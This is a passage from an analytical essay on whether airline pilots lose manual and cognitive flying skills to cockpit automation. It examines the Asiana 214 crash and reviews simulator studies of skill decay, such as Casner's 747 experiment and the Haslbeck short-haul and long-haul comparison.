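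Both Colgan pilots were probably tired. The captain had slept in the crew room at Newark three nights earlier, and was logged into the airline's scheduling system at 03:10 on the day of the crash. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle, slept on the way and again on a recliner in the crew room, and had cold symptoms. The NTSB treated fatigue as a safety issue but did not list it as a contributing factor.

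### How Asiana 214's autothrottle stopped controlling speed

Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The weather was clear, but the runway's glideslope beam was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent themselves.

The flying pilot was a captain training on the 777, and an instructor was monitoring him. Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, follows the approach in detail, drawing on the NTSB's final report:

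1. A controller told the crew to hold 180 knots until five miles from the airport. The pilot selected too shallow a descent, steepened it, and returned to the shallower rate while still well above the correct path. He crossed the final approach fix, 5.4 miles from the runway, 450 feet too high.
2. He set 3,000 feet as the target altitude in case they had to abandon the landing. This was above the aircraft.
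3. To descend faster, he selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the target altitude. Because that altitude was above him, the system tried to start a climb. The thrust levers moved forward and the nose rose slightly, though the aircraft was still descending.
4. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
5. The autothrottle switched to a mode called HOLD, in which thrust stays wherever the pilot leaves the levers. The word HOLD appeared on the displays, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

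With the autopilot off, switching off both pilots' flight directors at the same time would have restored automatic speed control by putting the autothrottle back into its speed mode. The flying pilot's flight director was off, but the instructor's stayed on.

At 500 feet the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots and only slightly high, but its engines were idling and it was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. It would soon be too slow and too low. The pilot raised the nose to stop sinking, which slowed the aircraft further. He later told investigators he had been afraid of failing his training flight if the runway's approach lights showed him far too low.

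The instructor did not notice the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the flying pilot did not notice it for at least 24, according to NTSB investigators quoted in Rosenkrans's *Lasting Impact* (2015). The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward below 100 feet, too late to climb away.

### What the pilots believed

All three pilots thought the autothrottle should have kept the aircraft at the selected speed. The flying pilot believed it was "always working", even after he had moved the levers by hand.

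He had some reason to think so. The 777's autothrottle has a "wake-up" feature that engages when the speed falls too low, which would have been about 124 knots on this approach, but it doesn't work in HOLD mode. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator on both accidents, says in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that many of the 777 pilots the team interviewed did not know this. Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, Asiana's training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise demonstrated the feature without it. One instructor had encountered the problem in flight and taught it to his students, including the accident pilot, but the airline never added it to its manuals.

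Other 777 operators told Sumwalt that pilots did not understand HOLD well, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, although Boeing had used the same logic on its widebody aircraft since the early 1980s. An investigation participant recalls in Informa Markets asking a United Airlines 777 captain, four years after the crash, whether the autothrottle would wake up in HOLD, and the captain answered incorrectly.

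So the system's design and documentation deserve some of the blame. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) gives the probable cause as the crew's mismanaged descent, the flying pilot's unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. The first contributing factor was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing and Asiana had described inadequately. The others were fatigue, nonstandard communication between the pilots, the flying pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches and the instructor's inadequate supervision. The NTSB asked for a simpler design and better training.

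Even so, misunderstanding the autothrottle does not explain why nobody looked at the speed. Cox found this hard to understand. The runway was in full view, and 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below 137 knots and the levers moving forward. The investigators' explanation was that people monitor a task less closely when they think a machine is doing it and they are busy with something else. By then the instructor was running a checklist and the flying pilot was trying to stop the descent.

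### Had the Asiana pilot lost skills or never gained them?

The pilot flying Asiana 214 was 45 and had 9,684 flight hours, including 3,729 as captain. The airline hired him as a cadet in 1994 with no flying experience. He flew the Boeing 737 and 747 as a first officer, became a 737 captain in 2005 and moved to the Airbus A320 in 2007. He had only 33 hours on the 777, over eight flights in three weeks.

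The NTSB's slides on the crash, *Operational Factors*, describe the pilot flying Asiana 214 as "experienced but lacked critical flying skills". Asiana's policy of encouraging pilots to use as much automation as possible probably contributed to this. Its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. One of the airline's co-pilots told investigators that he had never attempted a manual landing with passengers aboard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was 'very stressful' before crash*. Asiana's chief 777 pilot defended the training and said the pilot flying Asiana 214 could land manually.

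The NTSB did not list the policy as a contributing factor, but it concluded that the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if his training had included more hand-flying of the 777. In a *Safety Recommendation* (2014), it asked Asiana to allow more manual flight in training and on ordinary flights.

Decay is most plausible for two skills, the first of which is planning a descent. William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator, told a safety conference that the mental part of this skill "can atrophy from lack of practice", because pilots have less to work out when they follow a glideslope. The arithmetic, about 300 feet for every mile, is much the same as in the hand-flown descent from 35,000 feet, and the Asiana pilots could have used it to see that they were too high. Their error already mattered by the final approach fix. Boeing test pilots who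 later tried the approach in a simulator, starting from where the crew had crossed that fix, could not stabilise it by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate.

The other skill is trimming, which means adjusting the controls so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the column. The pilot never trimmed after disconnecting the autopilot. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the correct speed, so the few extra pounds as the aircraft slowed were easy to miss. Bramble suggested that he was used to not trimming because he did not trim the A320 by hand. He had earlier flown the 737 and 747, which pilots do trim by hand, so he had probably lost the habit of trimming. Six years on the A320 could have caused that loss even if he had hand-flown every approach.

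The evidence for never-skilling is that the Asiana pilot started as a cadet and was inadequately trained in visual approaches. The accident flight was his first visual approach in a real 777 without a glideslope, and he found it stressful. James Albright, a pilot who runs an aviation website, rejects over-reliance on automation as the explanation and blames, among other things, pilots with no background in visual approaches. He cites past accidents at Korean airlines, but these don't show how many of their pilots lack that background. If the pilots lacked it because they had always had a glideslope to follow, his explanation is also closer to the generational claim than he allows.

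But nobody compared this pilot's visual approaches in 2013 with those he flew in the 1990s, so he may have lost the skill or never had it. The instructor beside him also missed the low speed, and he was a 49-year-old former air force pilot with 12,307 hours who had not started as a cadet. However, it was his first flight as an instructor, and he had spent 17 years at the same airline.

Poor use of automation is the better-supported explanation. Vanderburgh advised pilots to drop to a lower level of automation when things went wrong, but the Asiana pilot tried another autopilot mode when he was already too high. When that mode did the wrong thing, he reduced the automation only partway, taking over the steering but leaving the thrust to an autothrottle that was no longer controlling it.

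### The three accidents compared

The comparison below concerns the pilot who was flying in each case.

| | Air France 447 | Colgan 3407 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and total hours | 32; 2,936 | 47; 3,379 | 45; 9,684 |
| Hours on type | 807 | 111 | 33 |
| Training route | Light aircraft and gliders, then Airbuses with envelope protection | Light aircraft, then a first-officer programme and turboprops | Cadet with no earlier flying, then Boeings and the A320 |
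| Type of failure | Pulled up after the autopilot disconnected; did not recognise the stall | Missed the loss of speed; pulled back at the stall warning | Misunderstood the autothrottle; missed the loss of speed |
| Fit with skill decay | Weak: no record of the skill at cruising altitude | Weak: problems from early in his flying | Plausible for descent planning and trimming |
| Fit with never-skilling | Plausible, but only for hand-flying at cruising altitude | Weak: he struggled in aircraft with little automation | Possible for visual approaches |
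| Fit with poor use of automation | Weak: the automation disconnected itself | Partial: nobody watched the speed while the autopilot flew | Strong |

No single explanation fits all three crashes, and the pilots' backgrounds do not point to one generation or training route. In each cockpit, someone whose background differed from the flying pilot's also failed to save the aircraft: an Air France captain who had started in older airliners, a Colgan first officer who had taught stall recovery, and a former military pilot at Asiana. They had different jobs from the flying pilots, so this is not a fair test of their training, but it makes it harder to argue that a different background would have been enough to prevent the crashes.

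### Why three crashes can't show how common the problem is

People usually cite these accidents because they seem to involve pilots who couldn't cope without automation. The accidents can show that such a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happens. But they can't show how common it is, because crashes picked for this reason would all show the problem whether it affected half of all pilots or very few.

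Suppose one pilot in a hundred flies poorly by hand, and these pilots are 20 times as likely as others to crash. They would account for about 17 percent of crashes. If half of all pilots flew poorly, with the same extra risk, they would account for about 95 percent. In either case, someone who searched enough years of records would find three crashes by such pilots.

Counting every crash would help researchers estimate how common poor hand-flying is, but they would still need to know how well pilots fly when they don't crash. Poor hand-fliers would also account for 17 percent of crashes if they made up 17 percent of pilots and crashed no more often than anyone else.

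Asiana 214 shows how misleading it can be to leave those pilots out. Its crew continued an unstable approach that they should have abandoned. The NTSB cited industry figures showing that crews continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to landing, so this error was less unusual than it looks in a crash report. Many other 777 pilots had also misunderstood HOLD and had not crashed. Both errors helped cause this accident, but neither was unusual enough to identify a crew that was about to crash.

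## Which skills do pilots lose when the automation does the work?

Simulator studies, unlike accident reports, can test pilots who have never crashed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues reported that airline pilots could still steer a Boeing 747 by hand reasonably well after years of relying heavily on automation, but often lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. After the Asiana 214 crash, the NTSB's Bramble similarly suggested that the mental part of planning a descent fades without practice.

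The result fits older research on forgetting, but whether automation caused the problem is less clear. All the pilots had learned to fly without automation, so their results are relevant to skill decay but not to never learning the skills at all.

### Four months without flying

The idea that different flying skills fade at different rates is older than the glass cockpit. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) taught two groups to fly a simulator by instruments, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after a four-month break. The trainees had forgotten much of the procedures, the separate steps a pilot must carry out in order. Their control of the aircraft had declined in only some respects, and never enough to matter in practice.

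In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), Casner compares control skills to tying shoes or riding a bike, which people learn by repetition and tend to keep. Cognitive skills require a pilot to stop and think about the situation. A pilot holding an altitude can also see the altimeter move as soon as the aircraft drifts, but gets no such cue after forgetting a step.

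But four months is short compared with a career. A review of skill-retention research by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 students practised a tracking task for one hour or eight and returned after breaks of up to two years. They retained less as the break grew longer, and after two years the extra practice no longer made a difference. Airline pilots have far more than eight hours of experience, but the result is a reason not to assume that control skills last indefinitely.

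### Sixteen pilots, three ways of flying

Casner's group asked whether years of supervising automation affect pilots the same way as not flying. The two situations differ because airline pilots can still switch the automation off for practice, and airlines expect them to check its work throughout the flight.

Seven captains and nine first officers from US airlines took part. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, 623 of them in the past year. All 16 said they had trained extensively in raw-data flying when they learned to fly. Eleven said they at least sometimes hand-flew with the flight director on to keep their skills sharp, but only two said they did the same with raw data.

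Each pilot flew a 747-400 simulator into Memphis, where most had never flown. A working 747 pilot in the other seat carried out any task they delegated, but did not offer advice or point out problems. This isolated each pilot's own ability, though on a real flight a colleague would catch some of the mistakes.

To test control skills, the researchers compared three conditions:

- With the autopilot on, the automation flew the route stored in the FMC.
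- With the autopilot off, the pilots moved the controls themselves to follow the flight director, and the autothrottle managed the thrust.
- In raw-data flying, the pilots had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, and set the thrust by hand.

The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, which is the climb away from an abandoned landing. To save time, they used the autopilot only for the arrival. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the needle showing the course reached the end of its scale.

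| Phase and assignment | Autopilot | Hand-flying with flight director | Raw-data flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: localizer | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: glideslope | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
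| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The columns add up to errors on about 6 percent of assignments when the pilots hand-flew with the flight director, and about 10 percent when they flew with raw data. Pilots who drifted off the localizer or glideslope noticed quickly and abandoned the approach. Recent practice made no significant difference during the arrival or the approach. Casner and colleagues judged these skills "largely intact" but rusty, and thought this was consistent with a 2010 study by Ebbatson and others.

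However, the paper contradicts itself about speed errors in the missed approach. The text reports that they were significantly more likely with the flight director, with an odds ratio of 9. The table gives the same ratio in the opposite direction, with odds of 12 to 20 in raw-data flying and 2 to 30 with the flight director. The authors seem to have swapped the names of the two conditions in one place. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, repeats both versions without comment.

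The table is probably right, because all the errors during the approach also came in raw-data flying, and pilots are more likely to miss a speed during a busy climb if they have to set the thrust themselves. If the table is right, these pilots missed more than a third of their speed assignments in the raw-data missed approach, and "largely intact" is somewhat generous. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, reaches a less reassuring conclusion, stated in its full title, that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills".

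On the arrival, the pilots missed more speeds when they hand-flew with the flight director and autothrottle than when they set the thrust by hand. Casner and colleagues suspected that, with the autopilot off, there was a problem with the autothrottle or with the pilots' understanding of it. The Asiana pilot was also flying with the autopilot disconnected and misunderstood the autothrottle. A speed error with the autothrottle on may therefore come from mismanaging the automation rather than from lost skill at controlling the aircraft.

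### Navigating without the computer

For the navigation test, the researchers took away the FMC, so the pilots had to use VORs, the ground radio beacons that aircraft navigated by before FMCs. All 16 pilots said they had trained extensively with VORs when they learned to fly, but none said they still practised with them even sometimes.

They still knew how to use the equipment. Only one pilot failed to tune a beacon, and only one had trouble flying to it. They made their serious errors when they had to follow the route on the chart and prepare for the next step. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it. The missed altitudes were off by an average of 4,686 feet.

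Four of the 16 pilots did not set the final approach course printed on the chart and passed at least two nautical miles east of the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing. Another three announced that point at least three miles too early or too late, so seven pilots misjudged it. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

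The pilots made errors on 17 percent of the navigation tasks (27 of 160), compared with 10 percent for raw-data flying, but the tasks were too different for the comparison to mean much. The size of the errors is more informative, because a pilot who is 15 knots too fast has usually let the airspeed drift, while one who is nearly 5,000 feet too high has probably stopped following the plan.

A pilot navigating by VOR radio beacons has to reset the equipment at each one, and so has to keep track of where the aircraft is and what comes next. With a flight management computer (FMC), the pilot can program the whole route before departure and, if nothing changes, fly it without keeping track of either.

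### Three hidden instrument failures

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures, then created three such failures. In two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong while others in the cockpit still worked. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed display wrong.

| | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
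| Checked other instruments | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or triggered the stall warning | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but much worse at acting on it. Seven of the eleven who checked another altimeter still strayed from their altitude, as did all five who did not check.

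In the airspeed failure, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stick shaker warned of an approaching stall. Half of the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the others had between 4 and 13. In one way this was harder than the Air France 447 failure, because all the displays showed the same wrong airspeed and the pilots had no correct reading to find.

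Fourteen of the 16 simulator pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, although only five added thrust. The pilots flying Air France 447 and Colgan 3407 had pulled back on the controls. The simulator pilots may have been more alert because they were in an experiment, but most remembered to lower the nose, the most important part of the response.

Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots are prone to forget how to recognise and handle instrument failures. Their results fit at least as well with another explanation, that these pilots may never have been taught a general method for diagnosing failures. The seven pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better than the others on any of the three failures. The researchers suggest that this practice covered only a few familiar failures. Casner told Inside Science, "We're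 not really teaching how to plan for investigating and troubleshooting".

### Do pilots lose skills because their minds wander?

About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They answered 1 for the task at hand, 2 for other thoughts about the flight, such as planning ahead, and 3 for anything unrelated to the flight.

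Pilots reported off-task thoughts in 20 percent of answers with the autopilot on, 12 percent when hand-flying with the flight director and 7 percent in raw-data flying. In the navigation test, the share fell from 20 percent with the flight management computer (FMC) to 5 percent without it. So most pilots made mistakes when they had to navigate for themselves, even though they were concentrating.

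Pilots who reported more off-task thoughts made more navigation errors. The correlation was .56, which accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. Pilots with a larger share of off-task thoughts over the whole session also got more stall warnings during the airspeed failure, with a correlation of .76. Off-task thoughts did not correlate significantly with errors in hand-flying. These estimates are rough because there were only 16 pilots. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about .1 to .8 for navigation errors and from about .4 to .9 for stall warnings.

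Casner and colleagues proposed that some pilots use the time automation frees up to follow the flight closely, which keeps their cognitive skills in use, while others let their minds wander, get no mental practice, and lose those skills over the years. If this is right, what pilots do while the automation is flying matters more than how many hours they spend with it.

In a companion study, *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 Boeing 747 pilots to fly a simulated arrival into New York, using the automation as they normally would. Werfelman describes the two studies as using the same simulator sessions, but the pilots in this one averaged 11,056 hours, compared with 17,844 in the other, and flew to a different airport.

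Casner and Schooler compared two levels of automation. At the higher level, the flight management computer managed the descent. At the lower level, it only steered between waypoints, and the pilot planned the descent. The higher level did free the pilots to think ahead. Thoughts about the wider flight made up 56 percent of their answers, compared with 29 percent at the lower level.

But off-task thoughts were about equally common at both levels, at 18 and 21 percent. They depended more on how the flight was going. Pilots reported them in 21 percent of answers when they were about to meet the next altitude or speed restriction, and in 7 percent when they were about to miss it. The rate peaked at 25 percent when neither pilot was operating the automation's controls. Casner and Schooler suggested that anyone's mind may wander this way in a supervisory role, and that this may have happened long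 before automation. Both levels were fairly automated, however, which may be why the difference between them had less effect than switching from the autopilot to hand-flying.

In the New York study, pilots who were struggling thought about the flight more. This makes it less likely that errors and off-task thoughts were correlated because doing badly made pilots' minds wander, which would produce the correlation without any loss of skill.

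Other explanations are possible. Some pilots may always have been less attentive and worse at navigation, even before they flew with an FMC. Weaker navigators may find it harder to follow what the FMC is doing, so they give up sooner. Tiredness on the day could also have caused both the mind-wandering and the errors. A few hours in a simulator cannot show how closely a pilot has followed the FMC over the previous twenty years. To test whether following it preserves navigation skills, researchers would have to ask randomly chosen pilots to follow it actively for months, then compare them with pilots who had carried on as usual.

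Mind wandering also causes problems even when pilots' skills are intact. In a later monitoring study described by UC Santa Barbara, uninterrupted pilots reported off-task thoughts up to half the time and often missed events as a result. This fits Bainbridge's warning about people who monitor automation and suddenly have to take over.

### Did these pilots lose anything?

We can only infer that these 16 pilots lost skill, because nobody had tested them when they still navigated by VOR, and they may always have found it difficult. The study also had no comparison group, such as pilots who still used VORs every week. Pilots in regular practice might have made some of the same mistakes, because the researchers used an unfamiliar airport and an unhelpful copilot.

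The number of pilots is a smaller problem. John Hansman, who directs MIT's International Center for Air Transportation, told Inside Science that 16 was reasonable for this kind of expensive simulator study. Fifteen of the 16 made at least one navigation error, so such errors are unlikely to be rare among similar pilots, but 16 pilots are too few to give a precise rate for all airline pilots.

The comparison between manual and cognitive skills is not quite fair. Most of the pilots sometimes hand-flew with the flight director, but none practised VOR navigation, so their navigation may have been worse because they had practised it less, not because cognitive skills fade faster. The two studies are more convincing together, because the trainees in the 1971 experiment practised neither kind of skill for the same four months and still forgot more of the procedures.

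Neither can settle the generational claim. Casner's pilots had spent 73 percent of their flight time in aircraft with a flight management computer, so they had roughly 4,800 hours each without one. Few people who begin flying today will get nearly that much practice. If the pilots' good control skills depended on that early experience, younger pilots may not have them.

Casner and colleagues similarly warned that changes in training, particularly less emphasis on basic handling or instrument scanning, "may invalidate" their findings. They recommended at least some additional practice flying on raw data, but noted that this advice assumes pilots mastered the skills in the first place. They also thought that following the flight director by hand was probably not enough to maintain instrument scanning skills, which supports the objection by Bone's reader to counting this as the lowest level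 of automation.

### What happened when students stopped calculating

*Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018), a master's thesis at Iowa State University, reports a flight-planning experiment that randomly assigned people to use automation. Volz and her supervisor, Michael Dorneich, published the work as a paper in 2020. They first interviewed six pilots, who thought calculation and estimation would be hardest for novices. The pilots were happy to leave exact calculations to a computer, but they wanted to be able to estimate the answer well enough to notice when the computer's result looked wrong.

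For the experiment, students with no experience of flight planning learned to work out headings, distances and fuel with an E6-B, a circular slide rule that pilots use. Each student practised until they got every answer right on a test. Five sessions followed, two weeks apart, and 46 of the 59 students completed them all. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three sessions between, one group kept using it, another used a computer version, and a third alternated between the two.

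| Group | Students | Correct in session 1 | Correct in session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule throughout | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| Computer in between | 16 | 77% | 37% |

The students who had used the computer lost 40 percentage points, twice as much as those who had kept using the slide rule. The difference was just statistically significant (p = .045). The computer group also found the last session more demanding than the first. The alternating group did not differ significantly from either other group.

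This experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it supports only a limited claim. No group took eight weeks off, so the experiment cannot show whether using the computer harmed the students' skills or had the same effect as not practicing. Even the students who used the slide rule every time got worse, mostly between the first two sessions, so they had probably not learned the method very well. They also got no feedback on their answers after the training.

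The students were beginners, so they are a poor guide to experienced captains. They may be a better guide to trainees who learn a manual method once, pass a test and then switch to the computer. Such trainees have formally learned the skill but may soon lose it. This would technically be skill decay, though the result would look much like never-skilling.

### Pilots who had been away

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a Honeywell study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, included the comparison group that Casner's study lacked. The researchers tested 24 pilots qualified on the Boeing 737 or the Airbus A320, in three groups of eight. One group met the recent-experience requirement for airline pilots, another had last flown their type 6 to 12 months earlier, and the third 12 to 24 months earlier. Each pilot flew seven scenarios on a simulated flight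 from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

Among the cognitive skills, collecting information, combining it and estimating seemed more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots who had been away for more than a year did the first three slightly less often. They retained their knowledge of normal climb and descent profiles, the terrain around Phoenix and the traffic at Los Angeles.

Knowledge of the automation itself seemed to fade most easily: how the FMC, autopilot, flight director and autothrottle work and interact, and what the mode displays mean. Knowledge of the basic principles of flight controls and engines lasted better. A pilot returning after a long break might therefore have more trouble managing the automation than understanding the aircraft.

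These findings are tentative because each group had only four pilots per aircraft type, and Lubold and colleagues relied mainly on analysing what the pilots said. They also concluded that time away was not the only cause of the losses. Their study measured the effect of not flying, whereas working airline pilots use the automation on every flight. Working pilots would probably keep the knowledge of modes and displays that the absent pilots lost, but could still lose the ability to navigate without those modes and displays.

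## How well does hand-flying last without practice?

Airline pilots who have done little hand-flying recently fly less precisely than pilots in regular practice, though most still stay within the limits of a licence test. In the largest simulator study, recent practice predicted precision better than total flight hours or time since flight school. Casner and colleagues had earlier judged control skills "largely intact", but they counted only fairly large errors, while the studies that found a decline measured much smaller ones.

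### How researchers measure hand-flying

Most of these studies had pilots fly an approach down the localizer and glideslope beams. Cockpit displays show in dots how far the aircraft is from each beam. On an Airbus, one dot on the glideslope is about 0.4 degrees, or about 130 feet too high or too low when the aircraft is 1,000 feet above the runway. European licence tests allow a deviation of up to one dot.

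A pilot who stays steadily half a dot above the beam can get the same overall score as one who keeps swinging through it. Ebbatson therefore measured how far pilots were from the beam on average separately from how much they wandered, in his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009).

Ebbatson also analysed how the pilots moved the controls. A large jet responds slowly, so a pilot can move the controls faster than the aircraft can follow. Two pilots may therefore fly the same path even though one makes a few small corrections and the other moves the wheel constantly. Ebbatson used Fourier analysis, which breaks a record of movements into slow and fast oscillations, and added up the power in each frequency band, including one for movements that repeat every 8 to 13 seconds. Flying the same path with less power in the control movements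 suggests more skill, and probably leaves the pilot more attention for other tasks. In an earlier experiment, he found that pilots' path-keeping barely changed over a training course, but the power of their control movements fell.

Examiners can also watch a flight and grade it. They may notice smoothness or anticipation that the numbers don't capture, but their grades are only useful if different examiners agree. In Ebbatson's main experiment, a second examiner independently graded 16 flights and agreed with the first on 15 of them about whether the flying was good or merely tolerable.

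### Two early studies

Veillette's 1995 simulator study comes closest to testing the magenta-line claim. He tested airline pilots on two versions of the same basic jet, one with traditional instruments and little automation, the other with a glass cockpit and a lot of automation. Ebbatson reports that the glass-cockpit pilots were significantly less accurate on several measures when tracking a course and flying an instrument approach, but doesn't say how large the difference was.

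Veillette did not record each pilot's background or recent hand-flying in detail, so the two groups may have differed in more than the type of cockpit they flew. Hand-flying skill also varied a good deal within the glass-cockpit group. Some of those pilots had presumably kept in practice, but the study couldn't show whether that explained the variation.

In Gillen's *Degradation of Piloting Skills* (2008), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, and their performance on all five fell below the level required for a US airline transport pilot certificate. US captains must hold that certificate, so any captains in the group had once met the standard. But Gillen had no earlier scores for these pilots, and no comparison group of pilots who still flew on basic instruments. He also cautioned that he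 had tested only a small part of flying, and that professional pilots' overall skills remained "both safe and highly competent".

### What recent practice predicted

Ebbatson collected the background information that Veillette had lacked. His 66 pilots all flew the Boeing 737 for one British low-fare airline. Each flew a simulated approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They had to slow down quickly, follow the beams in a crosswind, and then abandon the landing because the cloud was too low. All of them had just passed their annual licence check, so Ebbatson was comparing pilots whom examiners already considered safe. The examiners still rated 22 percent of them as tolerable but weak.

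The pilots had hand-flown between zero and ten approaches in the previous month, three on average. Those who had hand-flown more held a steadier airspeed on the approach. The correlation with speed variation was −.44, so recent practice accounted for about 19 percent of the differences in speed variation between pilots. Total flight hours did not correlate significantly with any measure. Hours on less automated airliners did not predict how well pilots held their path or speed, and their training route was also a poor predictor.

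Ebbatson concluded that recent practice outweighed long-term experience, but his figures support this less clearly than he suggests. He had 74 measures of performance, so about four would look significant by chance. The published p-values also imply that he used a more lenient, one-tailed test for recent practice than for lifetime hours on less automated aircraft. With a two-tailed test for both, five measures correlate significantly with recent practice and six with those lifetime hours. The strongest correlation (−.51) was between lifetime hours and rudder movement. Pilots with more of these hours moved the rudder less when they abandoned the landing. Early experience may therefore still affect how a pilot handles the controls, even if it does not show in the aircraft's path.

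Another problem is that pilots partly choose how often they hand-fly. Good pilots may do it more because they are good at it, which would produce the same correlation with airspeed even if practice made no difference.

### Short-haul and long-haul pilots

*Flying the Needles*, by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, compares pilots who got very different amounts of practice at work. A European airline randomly selected 126 of its pilots, which avoided the risk that only confident ones would volunteer. Short-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 and long-haul pilots a simulated A340. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a follow-up using the same data, gives each group's averages.

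| Group | Pilots | Age | Flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

In one study, pilots lost the autopilot and flight director eight minutes before landing and flew the rest of the approach into Munich on raw data, in gusty wind and low cloud. Whether they flew short-haul or long-haul predicted their accuracy best, and rank and age had only minor effects. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul pilots were typically 0.17 or 0.18 dots from the glideslope and long-haul pilots 0.31 to 0.41 dots, depending on their style of flying.

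The follow-up compared two styles, continually correcting towards the beam and accepting a small, steady offset. On the glideslope, 78 percent of short-haul pilots' results and 57 percent of long-haul pilots' results fitted the correcting style. That style usually went with smaller deviations and did not generally require larger stick movements. The long-haul pilots moved the stick more overall, and more often in two directions at once, which Airbus instructors discourage. Haslbeck and colleagues suggested that pilots with little recent practice may find the task more demanding and settle for less precision, but they could not separate this from the different handling of the two aircraft.

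An earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared the most practised group, 30 short-haul first officers, with the least practised, 27 long-haul captains. The captains' overall deviations from both the localizer and glideslope beams were more than twice as large. The effect sizes were very large (r = .73 for the localizer and .74 for the glideslope, where 0 means no difference between the groups), but comparing only these two groups exaggerates the difference one would find across all pilots. The 57 pilots were probably also part of the larger sample, so this result is not independent confirmation.

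### Skill decay or a difference between generations?

Captains and first officers on the same fleet flew similarly, although on average they had left flight school about 12 years apart. The fleets differed much more. This suggests that the date of a pilot's training did not matter most, because if it did, pilots who left flight school at about the same time should fly alike, whichever aircraft they now fly. The youngest pilots, who had the fewest hours, belonged to the more accurate fleet, and in the 57-pilot comparison they clearly outperformed the oldest and most experienced, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple claim that younger pilots fly worse.

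Skill decay explains this better. A captain can train well, fly accurately for years, move to long-haul flights and then lose precision because they make only three or four landings a month. Ebbatson's pilots all flew the 737, so aircraft type is less likely to be the whole explanation for the long-haul results. Route schedules largely determine how many landings a long-haul pilot gets, which makes it less likely that the skilled pilots in Ebbatson's study had simply chosen to practise more.

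But nobody tested the same pilots before and after they moved to long-haul flying. The researchers also didn't retest the long-haul pilots after some practice to see whether they could quickly regain the skill. The A340 is much heavier than the A320 and flies its approach about 17 knots faster, so some of the difference may still come from the aircraft.

The long-haul study provides less evidence about automation than its title suggests. It compared two highly automated fleets and counted landings, not hours on autopilot, so the result mainly shows the effect of having few opportunities to land. Automation may add to that effect by taking over much of the remaining flying, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

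Never-skilling is even harder to rule out. The experiments took place in 2011 and 2013, so the long-haul captains had left flight school around 1988 and the short-haul first officers around 2006. They had all trained to fly manually before learning to use airliner automation. If later pilots received much less of that training, experiments on these groups could not detect the effect. Nor could they detect a weakness shared by all four groups, because the researchers compared the groups only with one another. The results are evidence against a large difference between these cohorts at one airline, but they don't show what would happen to pilots who had never flown accurately by hand.

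### How much precision did the pilots lose?

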